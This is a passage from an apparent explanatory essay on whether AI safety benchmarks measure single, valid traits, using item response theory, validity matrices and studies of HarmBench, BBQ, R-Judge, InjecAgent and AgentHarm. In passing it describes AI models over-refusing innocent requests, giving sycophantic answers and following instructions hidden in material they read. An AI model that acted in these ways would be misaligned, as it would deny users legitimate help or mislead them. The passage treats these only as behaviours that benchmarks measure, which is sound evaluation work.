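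The same contrast is also the best reply to the argument. If different models behave differently with the same scaffolding, then something about the model matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a model's properties are worth evaluating. Many buyers have to choose a model before anyone has built the rest of the system, or plan to use it in a dozen products. A disposition also doesn't have to show in every condition. A wine glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it survives a fall. One can define a model's trait as its average behaviour over a stated range of scaffolding and contexts, and compare models on that average.

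Such an average is a good guide when models keep roughly the same order across the range. Anthropic reports results on harmful requests for four of the Claude versions, both with and without a system prompt. Without one, Claude Fable 5 did best, followed by Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. On Anthropic's consumer website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the first three kept their order, but Fable 5.1 rose from last place to a virtual tie for first, at 99.53% against 99.54%. Rejecting Fable 5.1 on its score without a system prompt would have been a mistake if the buyer's product was going to carry similar instructions, but not otherwise. The definition of the trait therefore has to include the conditions of use. The contracting officer might define it this way: with the agency's own system prompt and document search, and with questions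 from both staff and the public, the assistant does not state anything it believes to be false, and says so when it has not checked.

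## Checking whether a safety score measures one thing

A buyer who has defined a trait still has to check whether all of a test's questions measure it. If they measure several traits, two models can reach the same score in different ways, and the buyer cannot tell from the total which model has the trait that matters. Psychologists have methods for detecting this from the pattern of answers, without a theory of what goes on inside the test-taker.

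Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied these methods to HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that averages five datasets into one safety score. Four of the datasets concern harmful requests, and the researchers asked whether these four measure a model's tendency to decline such requests, which they called "harmful refusal". They chose this trait because developers train models specifically to refuse, so it seemed a strong candidate for being a single trait. HELM's makers do not explicitly propose that the datasets measure it. If even harmful refusal turns out not to be a single trait, broader ones such as "safety" are unlikely to be.

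Of the four datasets, only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, left enough variation to study. On each of the other three, the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average. Testers call a dataset saturated when nearly every system passes nearly every item and the test therefore no longer separates them. These three may still separate weaker models.

HarmBench has three types of prompt. Standard prompts ask outright for something harmful, contextual prompts place the request in a longer scenario, and copyright prompts ask the model to reproduce protected text. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, graded each reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark. Their table of passes and fails covers 81 models on 398 items (199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright).

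### How item response theory works

Adding up a row of this table gives a model's score, but it throws away the pattern. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that keep the pattern, by explaining each pass or fail through the test-taker's latent level and the properties of the item. The two-parameter version gives the chance of a pass as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the language model's level on the trait, which nobody observes directly. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance rises around that point, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If an item has b = 0 and a = 1, a model with θ = 1 passes it 73% of the time, and one with θ = −1 passes it 27% of the time. If a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two models much better.

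A computer estimates all the θ, *a* and *b* values together from the table. The resulting scale has no natural zero. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the scale's values depend on which systems took the test. For example, an item that is hard for 2024 models may be easy for 2026 models.

The formula contains only one θ for each model, which has two testable consequences. First, if every a is positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass each item, so models should rank in the same order on copyright prompts as on cybercrime prompts, apart from chance. Second, once θ is known, passing one item gives no further information about passing another. If models that pass one copyright prompt pass the other copyright prompts more often than their θ predicts, something other than θ also affects the results. Differences in difficulty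 are not evidence of this, because b already accounts for them. That is why the researchers needed the formula and could not just compare pass rates for the three types.

The formula also shows why items in a saturated test give little information about θ. An item's information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a pass. It is greatest when P is 0.5 and falls to about a fifth of that when P is 0.95. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, nevertheless found that the method could separate models near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, one of HELM's saturated datasets, 67 of their 77 models scored above 0.95, yet the estimates of θ for those models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart. On a set of 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, so the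 difference is real, but the exact position of the better model depends on a single reply.

Testers can use the same measure of information to shorten a test, by choosing the items that are most informative about the model they are testing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated several benchmark scores from about ten such items, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The short test will have the same faults as the full one. If the full score mixes several traits, for example, the estimate will mix them too.

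### One dimension against several

To find out how many θs HarmBench needs, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the table, fitted several statistical models to the rest and used each to predict the hidden results. They did this five times, hiding different cells each time. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of a pass would score about 0.63.

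| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter formula | 0.470 |
| One dimension, same discrimination for every item | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions, worked out from the data alone | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three dimensions, one for each type of prompt | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, one for each subject, such as cybercrime | 0.255 |

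The 0.470 should not count for much. The two-parameter formula includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so its worse result suggests that it fitted noise or was fitted badly. The fair comparison, which the researchers also rely on, is between 0.322 for the best one-dimensional model and 0.258 for the three-dimensional model. These figures mean that the models gave what happened a typical probability of roughly 72% and 77%, respectively. The gain in accuracy is modest but very steady. The three-dimensional model did better in all five rounds, by between 0.060 and 0.067, and even the worst of its twenty fits in each round beat the best one-dimensional fit.

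Seven dimensions predicted slightly better still but required estimating many more quantities, and Stewart and colleagues preferred three. Their evidence is against a single dimension, and they do not take three to be the true number.

Scores on the three dimensions are related. Models that do well on standard prompts tend to do well on contextual ones, with a correlation of 0.79. Copyright scores correlate at 0.45 with standard scores and 0.60 with contextual scores. Squaring the correlations shows that standard and contextual scores share about 62% of their variance, while standard and copyright scores share only about 20%.

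Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items to check whether they were the whole problem. On the remaining 298 items, separate dimensions for standard and contextual prompts still predicted better than one dimension in all five new rounds, but the gap shrank to 0.278 against 0.293. They compared only two-parameter versions here, so a one-dimensional model with a minimum chance of passing might close some of the gap. A buyer could reasonably treat the 298 items as a rough measure of refusal and look at the two prompt types separately when the choice is close.

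### Why copyright prompts behave differently

A model can pass a standard prompt, such as a request for help with a weapon, by recognising the danger and declining. It can pass a copyright prompt in the same way, or because it never memorised the text. Stewart and colleagues think memorisation is the main influence on the copyright items and probably the reason they separate so cleanly. A small model that has memorised little of its training text could then do well on copyright without any tendency to refuse, while a large one that has memorised whole chapters has to decline to pass.

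This explanation is plausible, but the audit did not test it. Someone could test it by reading the replies that passed and counting how many were refusals and how many were failed attempts to reproduce the text. If most of the passes by small models are failed attempts, then a quarter of HarmBench's items give models credit for not knowing the text. That may be acceptable to a buyer worried about infringement, since a model cannot infringe copyright with text it cannot reproduce, but those passes are not evidence that the model tends to refuse.

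### Two models with the same total

The following example is invented, but uses the real number of items of each type.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (199 items) | 179 (90%) | 123 (62%) |
| Contextual (99 items) | 79 (80%) | 50 (51%) |
| Copyright (100 items) | 10 (10%) | 95 (95%) |
| Total (398 items) | 268 (67%) | 268 (67%) |

The two models tie on the leaderboard. An agency that runs a public helpline should prefer A, because B complies with more than a third of direct harmful requests. A publisher that wants drafting help and whose staff have no reason to ask about weapons may prefer B, because A reproduces other publishers' text nearly every time someone asks for it.

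A single θ per model cannot describe this pair. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that item response theory can give two models with the same accuracy different values of θ if their errors fall on items that differ in discrimination. A's θ might therefore be higher or lower than B's. But the model with the higher θ would have the better chance on every item, and the table shows A far ahead on two item types and B far ahead on the third. With this many items, chance cannot produce such a reversal. Real pairs will rarely be so extreme, because all three dimensions correlate positively, but the same problem occurs on a smaller scale whenever two models have similar totals and different profiles.

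A contracting officer with five offers has far too little data to repeat the statistical analysis, but can ask each seller for results by type of prompt, using HarmBench's published categories. If the seller also supplies the result for each item, the officer can regroup the items to fit the agency's own definition of the trait.

### Comparing developers item by item

If refusal alone determined the answers, two models with the same θ would also have the same chance of passing a given item, whether they came from OpenAI or Anthropic. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another at the same latent level. Test-makers developed the analysis of such items to find exam questions that might be unfair to some groups. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used it to compare people with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge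 Using Differential Item Functioning*.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal level and compared the developers only within each band. Suppose that 8 of 10 OpenAI models in the top band pass an item, and 3 of 6 Anthropic models do. The odds of a pass are 4 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, which gives an odds ratio of 4. The researchers pool the three bands into one odds ratio for each item, and a ratio near 1 means that the developer makes little or no difference.

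With 398 items, some ratios will be large by chance. To allow for this, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer had no effect and recorded the largest difference in each. They flagged a real item only if its difference exceeded 95% of those largest differences. They flagged 13 items when they matched models on the single HarmBench score, but only one when they matched models on their level for the relevant type of prompt.

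This fits the idea that the single score caused the apparent bias. Two models can have equal totals even though one is stronger on standard prompts and the other on copyright prompts. If they come from different developers, individual items will seem to favour one developer or the other, although nothing is wrong with the items. Matching models on their scores within each prompt type removes this apparent bias.

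The method can also remove a real difference. If one developer had trained its models specifically to protect copyrighted text, they would do better on all 100 copyright items, and their estimated copyright levels, which come from those items, would rise too. The method would then compare them with models from the other developer that had equally high estimated levels, and flag nothing. Smaller differences would also be hard to detect, because 11 models spread over three bands average fewer than four per band. So the fall from 13 flags to one does not show that the developers' models behave alike. A stricter reader could also doubt the original 13, because models from one developer share training methods and are not independent cases.

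Two groups of models can differ in average score without any single item being unusually hard for one of them. Models available only through their developers' services passed 78% of HarmBench, and models with downloadable weights passed 51%, yet the researchers flagged no item in that comparison. No item stood out as harder for the models with downloadable weights than their lower refusal levels would predict.

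### How far to trust the audit

Human tests often have thousands of takers, whereas this audit had 81 models, some of them closely related, such as three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation tools that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings and item estimates when models are few or unusually distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same weakness in real data. They split their models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%.

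These findings are a good reason to distrust any claim that a particular HarmBench item is hard or informative. They are weaker evidence against the claim that one dimension is too few, because that claim depends on how well whole statistical models predict hidden results. The three-dimensional model's groups of items were also fixed in advance, so it could not gain a dimension just to fit a family of similar AI models. This evidence is still limited because the hidden results came from the same 81 AI models as the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a harder test by predicting the answers of AI models they had left out entirely. A second dimension improved those predictions greatly, a third improved them less and a fourth only a little. But they analysed eight benchmarks together, so their result supports the general point about safety scores more than the specific one about HarmBench.

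In a separate 2026 article, Preston Botter, a co-author of the audit, described eight open problems in applying psychometrics to language models. Stewart and colleagues cite three of them as limits on their own work. Two concern estimating item properties from a small pool of related models, where good predictions alone do not prove that the estimates are right. The third is that nobody has yet established how to choose the matching items, or how to state the uncertainty, when comparing small groups of related models. These problems also affect the simpler methods in the audit.

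Others might choose a different pass mark. The strict one used here treats a reply that one judge marks slightly below the top the same as full compliance, and Stewart and colleagues concede that another threshold could reveal gradations that theirs discards. The three saturated datasets would still be saturated under a more lenient threshold, since it could only raise their pass rates.

The judges worry me less as a source of random error than as a source of pattern.

 

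If both language models used as judges were stricter about a partly recited song than about a vague answer on weapons, that alone would make the copyright items correlate, and part of the third dimension would reflect how the judges grade. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grading system, so their conclusions apply to HELM's version of the benchmark. Having people grade a sample of each type of reply would show whether the judges treat the types differently.

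The age of the pool also limits its use to anyone buying now, because its newest models date from November 2025. OpenAI's models already averaged 87% on HarmBench and Anthropic's 89%, so the benchmark may no longer distinguish between the products an agency is likely to consider.

### Composite scores that are useful anyway

A score can be useful without measuring one trait. Doctors and midwives give a newborn baby an Apgar score by rating heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and adding up the points. The five signs don't have to reflect one trait, so finding two dimensions in a factor analysis would not be a reason to reject the score. It is useful because it summarises the baby's condition quickly and low totals go with a higher risk of death. This kind of score is called a composite index, and a safety score could be one too. Stewart and colleagues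 accept that a combined score may be enough for ranking overall safety.

Defending the score as an index requires reasons for its weights. In HarmBench, copyright accounts for a quarter of the total only because 100 of the 398 items are about copyright. If each type of prompt counted equally, the invented Model B would score 69% and Model A 60%, instead of tying. An index also needs evidence that it correlates with some outcome the buyer cares about, as the Apgar score does.

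Models that score high on one part of a safety score should tend to score high on the others, or the buyer should know that they do not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering innocent requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, so the results partly cancel out in a plain average. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the three benchmarks agreed closely, and 25 items were enough to reproduce the combined ranking almost perfectly.

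The reversed composite is the better measurement, but it measures strictness, so a model scores higher for turning away innocent questions. That would mislead a buyer like the poison-control office, which has reason to combine refusals and helpful answers in one score even though models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. To combine them, the office must decide how many innocent callers it is willing to turn away to prevent one harmful answer, and it can't get that number from the table of passes and fails.

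## Checking whether different tests of the same trait agree

A table of passes and fails on a benchmark's questions can reveal that the benchmark mixes several traits, but it cannot confirm that the benchmark measures the trait in its name. Results may correlate across questions only because all the questions reward the same irrelevant skill. To rule this out, a tester has to compare the benchmark with others. Tests of the same trait should rank models in much the same order (convergent evidence), and tests of different traits should rank them differently (discriminant evidence). When two sellers report "safety" scores from different benchmarks, a contracting officer can meaningfully compare them only if the two benchmarks would have ranked the products alike.

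### Separating a trait from the method that measures it

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit". A model's score on a multiple-choice honesty test depends on its honesty, but also on whatever helps it with multiple-choice questions. If the scores agree with those from a second multiple-choice honesty test, the shared format may be the whole reason. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented matrix below covers honesty and refusal, each tested once by multiple choice and once in free conversation graded by a language model.

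| | Honesty, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Honesty, conversation | Refusal, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Honesty, conversation | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Refusal, conversation | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 | (0.87) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske's most basic requirement is that two different methods of measuring one trait should correlate well above zero. These correlations are modest, at 0.35 for honesty and 0.40 for refusal. They should also be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method, and they are, since those are 0.20 and 0.15. However, they fall far short of the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.70 and 0.65 and should be lower. A last requirement, that the traits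 relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, can only be checked with at least three traits.

The matrix also gives a rough estimate of how much the format affects scores. The estimate assumes that trait and format contribute to the score independently and that the two formats have nothing in common. Tests that share only a format correlate at 0.675 on average, and tests that share neither trait nor format correlate at 0.175. The difference, 0.50, is the share of the variance that comes from the format. The trait's share is the average correlation between the two tests of one trait, 0.375. That leaves 0.125 for random error, which fits the average reliability of 0.875. So if a seller reports high multiple-choice scores for both honesty and refusal, the buyer has much less evidence than two independent results would provide.

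Real matrices can look worse, as in the data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 and Campbell and Fiske later reprinted. Classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty, even though the honesty ratings were quite reliable.

A test can also fail by agreeing too well with tests of something else. In the 1930s, R. L. Thorndike compared a test of "social intelligence" with an ordinary test of mental ability. Three of the social subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the mental-ability subtests that used a similar task. Campbell and Fiske called this the classic case. Critics of AI safety benchmarks now make much the same complaint.

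### How 56 AI benchmarks compare

AI benchmarks don't fit neatly into such a matrix because their designers did not vary traits and methods systematically. There is also no established, validated test of refusal or honesty to check a new one against. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, got around this by comparing whole groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to commercial products such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

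Desai and colleagues decided which benchmarks ought to agree by grouping those whose designers had described their purpose in similar terms. For example, they put a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" under safety detection. Where HELM had already classified a benchmark, they used HELM's category. This gave them four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior). Some groups are loose. Unsafe behavior, for instance, includes a test of knowledge useful for making weapons and a test of sycophancy, which few people would expect to rank models alike.

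They then dropped eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, with the best model barely ahead of the median one. The other four ranked models by how well they followed formatting instructions. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to answer in a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two orderings of models.

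Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks did not, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Many pairs of benchmarks within refusal, safety detection and bias had correlations near or below zero, so a model could score well on one refusal benchmark and poorly on another. Desai and colleagues also used item response theory to predict individual answers on two benchmarks with the same label. Giving each model a separate trait level for each benchmark improved the predictions more for safety benchmarks than for capability ones, though the improvement was small in both cases.

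The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Apart from summarization, which did stand out, tests of the same capability had the same average correlation as tests of different capabilities, to two decimal places. A model card that lists separate scores for reasoning and knowledge may therefore give the same information twice. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could hide real differences between reasoning and knowledge.

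### Answer format against concept

Desai and colleagues also checked for the fault in the invented matrix. For pairs of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used two factors to predict agreement: whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared an answer format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a key, and free answers that a language model grades. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept, so sharing a format predicted about twice as large an increase in agreement.

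Dividing the benchmarks only into those graded by a language model and all the others raised the coefficient for format to 0.526 and lowered the one for concept to −0.058. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because, in this part of the study, language models graded only refusal benchmarks, so "graded by a model" and "about refusal" were nearly the same category. The only refusal benchmark not graded by a model was a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench. It agreed better with other multiple-choice tests than with the model-graded refusal tests, but one test is too few to support a firm conclusion. The comparison with three formats is fairer, because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple-choice and free answers.

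Bias benchmarks gave clearer evidence that a benchmark's design affects its scores. Several report separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores. The reverse was true, and the average correlation was 0.72 higher within benchmarks than between them. This may be partly because models with more gender bias also tend to have more racial bias, but that would not explain why gender scores agree so poorly between benchmarks.

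Most of these findings held when the researchers changed the models or the grader. Eight of the nine main results appeared both in the 27 models released before October 2024 and in the 26 released later. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21. All nine results also held when a different language model regraded four of the benchmarks. This is some reassurance about automated judges, although two language models may grade in similar ways.

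### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

Officials who ask for a bias score will often get accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues looked at eleven commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Whenever a developer reported bias results, BBQ accuracy was the only measure or one of two. It was the only one for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

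In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it associates strength with men, or because it reasons carelessly and guesses. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

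BBQ also has questions in which the passage supplies the answer, and these are even closer to ordinary reading comprehension. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind MASK, found that scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous questions. Averaging the two sets of scores mixes a measure of reading comprehension with what may be a measure of bias. An officer can ask the seller for a separate score on the ambiguous questions and for BBQ's own bias score, which measures how often the errors follow the stereotype.

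Another benchmark in the bias group, from the DecodingTrust collection, may penalize knowledge. The model uses facts such as a person's education, race and gender to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and the benchmark measures how far the predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may produce bigger differences and a worse score. In Desai and colleagues' data, scores on this benchmark were more closely related to scores on knowledge tests than to scores on other bias tests, and the relationship with knowledge tests was negative.

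Discriminant evidence can also support a label, as tests of over-refusal (turning away innocent requests) show. If these tests detect a fault that refusal tests miss, models that do well on refusal should not automatically do well on over-refusal. The average correlation between the two groups of tests was −0.42, and OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal tests, was much closer to its own group than to any capability group. The refusal and over-refusal tests may still measure strictness in opposite directions, as the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined seemed to, but −0.42 is far from −1, so a buyer cannot work out a model's over-refusal score from its refusal score alone.

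### Four tests of safe agents

The same difficulty arises with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for agent safety. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads and checks whether the agent follows them. AgentDojo does this too, but only five models completed it. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each one it completes.

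Eighteen models completed the first two tests and AgentHarm. Four of them illustrate how much the models' ranking changed from test to test. The R-Judge column gives the share of safe records that a model labelled safe. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
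| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

A shortage of questions cannot explain this, because when Wang and colleagues split each of these three benchmarks in half, the halves ranked the models almost identically. The scoring rules are more likely to be part of the explanation. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model such as Llama-3.1-8B may rank first partly because it fails at the tasks it attempts. The same model gave usable answers to only 116 of the 300 InjecAgent items. Its score of 0.32 is based on those 116, and could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74 depending on how one counts the other 184.

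R-Judge's main score has a more basic flaw. It uses F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Imagine a program that labels everything unsafe without reading it. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply π, the proportion of records that are unsafe, and so

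F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini, which was best at recognising safe records, scored only 0.702. If 90% of the records had been unsafe, the program would have scored 0.947.

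Statisticians have long known that F1 behaves like this, and it is a reasonable score when false alarms do little harm. But an agency that used such a model to monitor its agents would stop all legitimate work. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A buyer can avoid the problem by asking for both success rates.

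### Why a handful of models is not enough

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between recognising safe records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm (rank correlation +0.02). The first seven models had suggested a trade-off, with those better at recognising safe records doing worse on AgentHarm (−0.64), as might happen if cautious agents saw danger everywhere. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

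If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their rank correlation still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.41 for seven models and 0.50 for five. A contracting officer with five offers therefore cannot tell from those offers alone whether two benchmarks agree. The officer has to rely on larger studies or use the scores that Desai and colleagues have published for 53 models.

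A sample of eighteen is also small. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Their results are good evidence that these benchmarks cannot replace one another, but not that R-Judge and AgentHarm are unrelated in general.

### Safety scores as capability scores in disguise

The title *Safetywashing* refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. To measure how easily this could happen, Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark results that varied most across the models. It accounted for 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and results on each safety benchmark.

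| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. On this evidence, a developer could raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so that test was clearly measuring something other than capability. This suggests that scores rise with capability on tests of moral knowledge, but not necessarily on tests of behaviour. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without checking.

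The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. One study measured calibration in two ways across chat models. The Brier score, which averages the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of the gap between confidence and success rate correlated with it at only 0.20. A Brier score is useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but between different models it mostly reflects differences in accuracy.

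These results are from 2024, and an agency would not buy any of the models in that study today. The method is still useful, but it cannot show on its own whether a safety test is really measuring capability. A high correlation with capability may mean that it is, or that more capable models really are safer, for instance because their developers also spend more on safety training. A low correlation does not show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that gave each model a random score would have a low correlation with every other measure.

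Partial correlation goes a step further. It measures how far two scores still agree once one has removed from each whatever capability predicts. If r is the correlation between two honesty tests, and a and b are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.70. If each correlates at 0.80 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.17, so capability accounts for nearly all of their agreement. If each correlates at only 0.40 with capability, the partial correlation is 0.64, so the tests share something besides capability, which may be honesty.

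Wang and colleagues applied a rank-based version of this adjustment, measuring capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. After the adjustment, AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with how well 19 models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing. R-Judge and InjecAgent showed no clear link to jailbreak resistance. AgentHarm also had almost no correlation with over-refusal, so its high scorers were not just refusing everything. This is what one would hope for from a test of willingness to do harm. However, the interval around the 0.72 estimate is very wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and it could include zero if the models that failed to complete AgentHarm had done well on it. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test also both used OpenAI graders, a shared method that could inflate the correlation, but using a different grader for AgentHarm lowered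 it only to 0.67.

Adjusting for capability with knowledge tests can remove too little of its effect, because these tests do not measure skill with tools. It may also remove part of the trait itself, because a model has to understand a request to see that it is dangerous. Whether to adjust depends on how the buyer defines the trait. An agency that wants a system to recognise danger has no reason to discount the understanding this requires, but it does have a reason if it wants to know whether the developer's safety training added anything.

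### Model size and the general factor

Capability scores raise a similar problem, because they may partly reflect the size of the model. Kearns (2026) examined 4,395 models with downloadable weights on 19 reasoning tasks in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after he removed what each model's number of parameters predicted. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, found one factor that made up 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor, which other researchers had taken for general ability, is mostly a stand-in for size.

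He proposes a "structured capabilities model" instead, in which a system's size influences several capabilities, and these produce its scores with some error. Fitting the model gave three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The model also predicted results on tasks he had held back slightly better than a rival method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

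The argument about size is weaker than Kearns's thesis suggests. Size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, and tasks still agreed a fair amount after accounting for size. Kearns also fitted a version that ignored size but let scores level off near the top and bottom of the scale, and it split the shared variance almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%). So the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of how he treated the scale, rather than because he accounted for size.

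Kearns's warning is still relevant to safety scores, although he tested none. Any two traits that change with model size will correlate, and a sample of models ranging from tiny to huge will exaggerate the agreement between them. A buyer choosing among five large commercial models should expect the tests to agree less than they did in such a sample. Developers of commercial models often do not publish parameter counts, so buyers usually cannot make Kearns's correction and have to use capability scores instead.

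### When disagreement is not a fault

Weak agreement in either audit does not necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues note that safety concepts may depend on the task, the user and the standard applied, so weak agreement can reflect the nature of the trait. Wang and colleagues never expected their four benchmarks to agree, because spotting danger in a record and declining a harmful task are different behaviours.

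This defence is fair, but if two refusal benchmarks disagree because they measure different kinds of refusal, neither supports a claim about refusal in general, and the seller has to use a narrower name. The defence is also too easy to raise once the scores are known, so a buyer should decide which tests ought to agree before seeing any scores, preferably with help from people who have no stake in the answer. Wang and colleagues tried something similar. They gave seven language models neutral descriptions of the four benchmarks and asked whether each benchmark measured blocking harm or recognising risk. The answers matched the researchers' own classification in 27 of 28 cases, but the researchers had already seen the results when they wrote the two categories.

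### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

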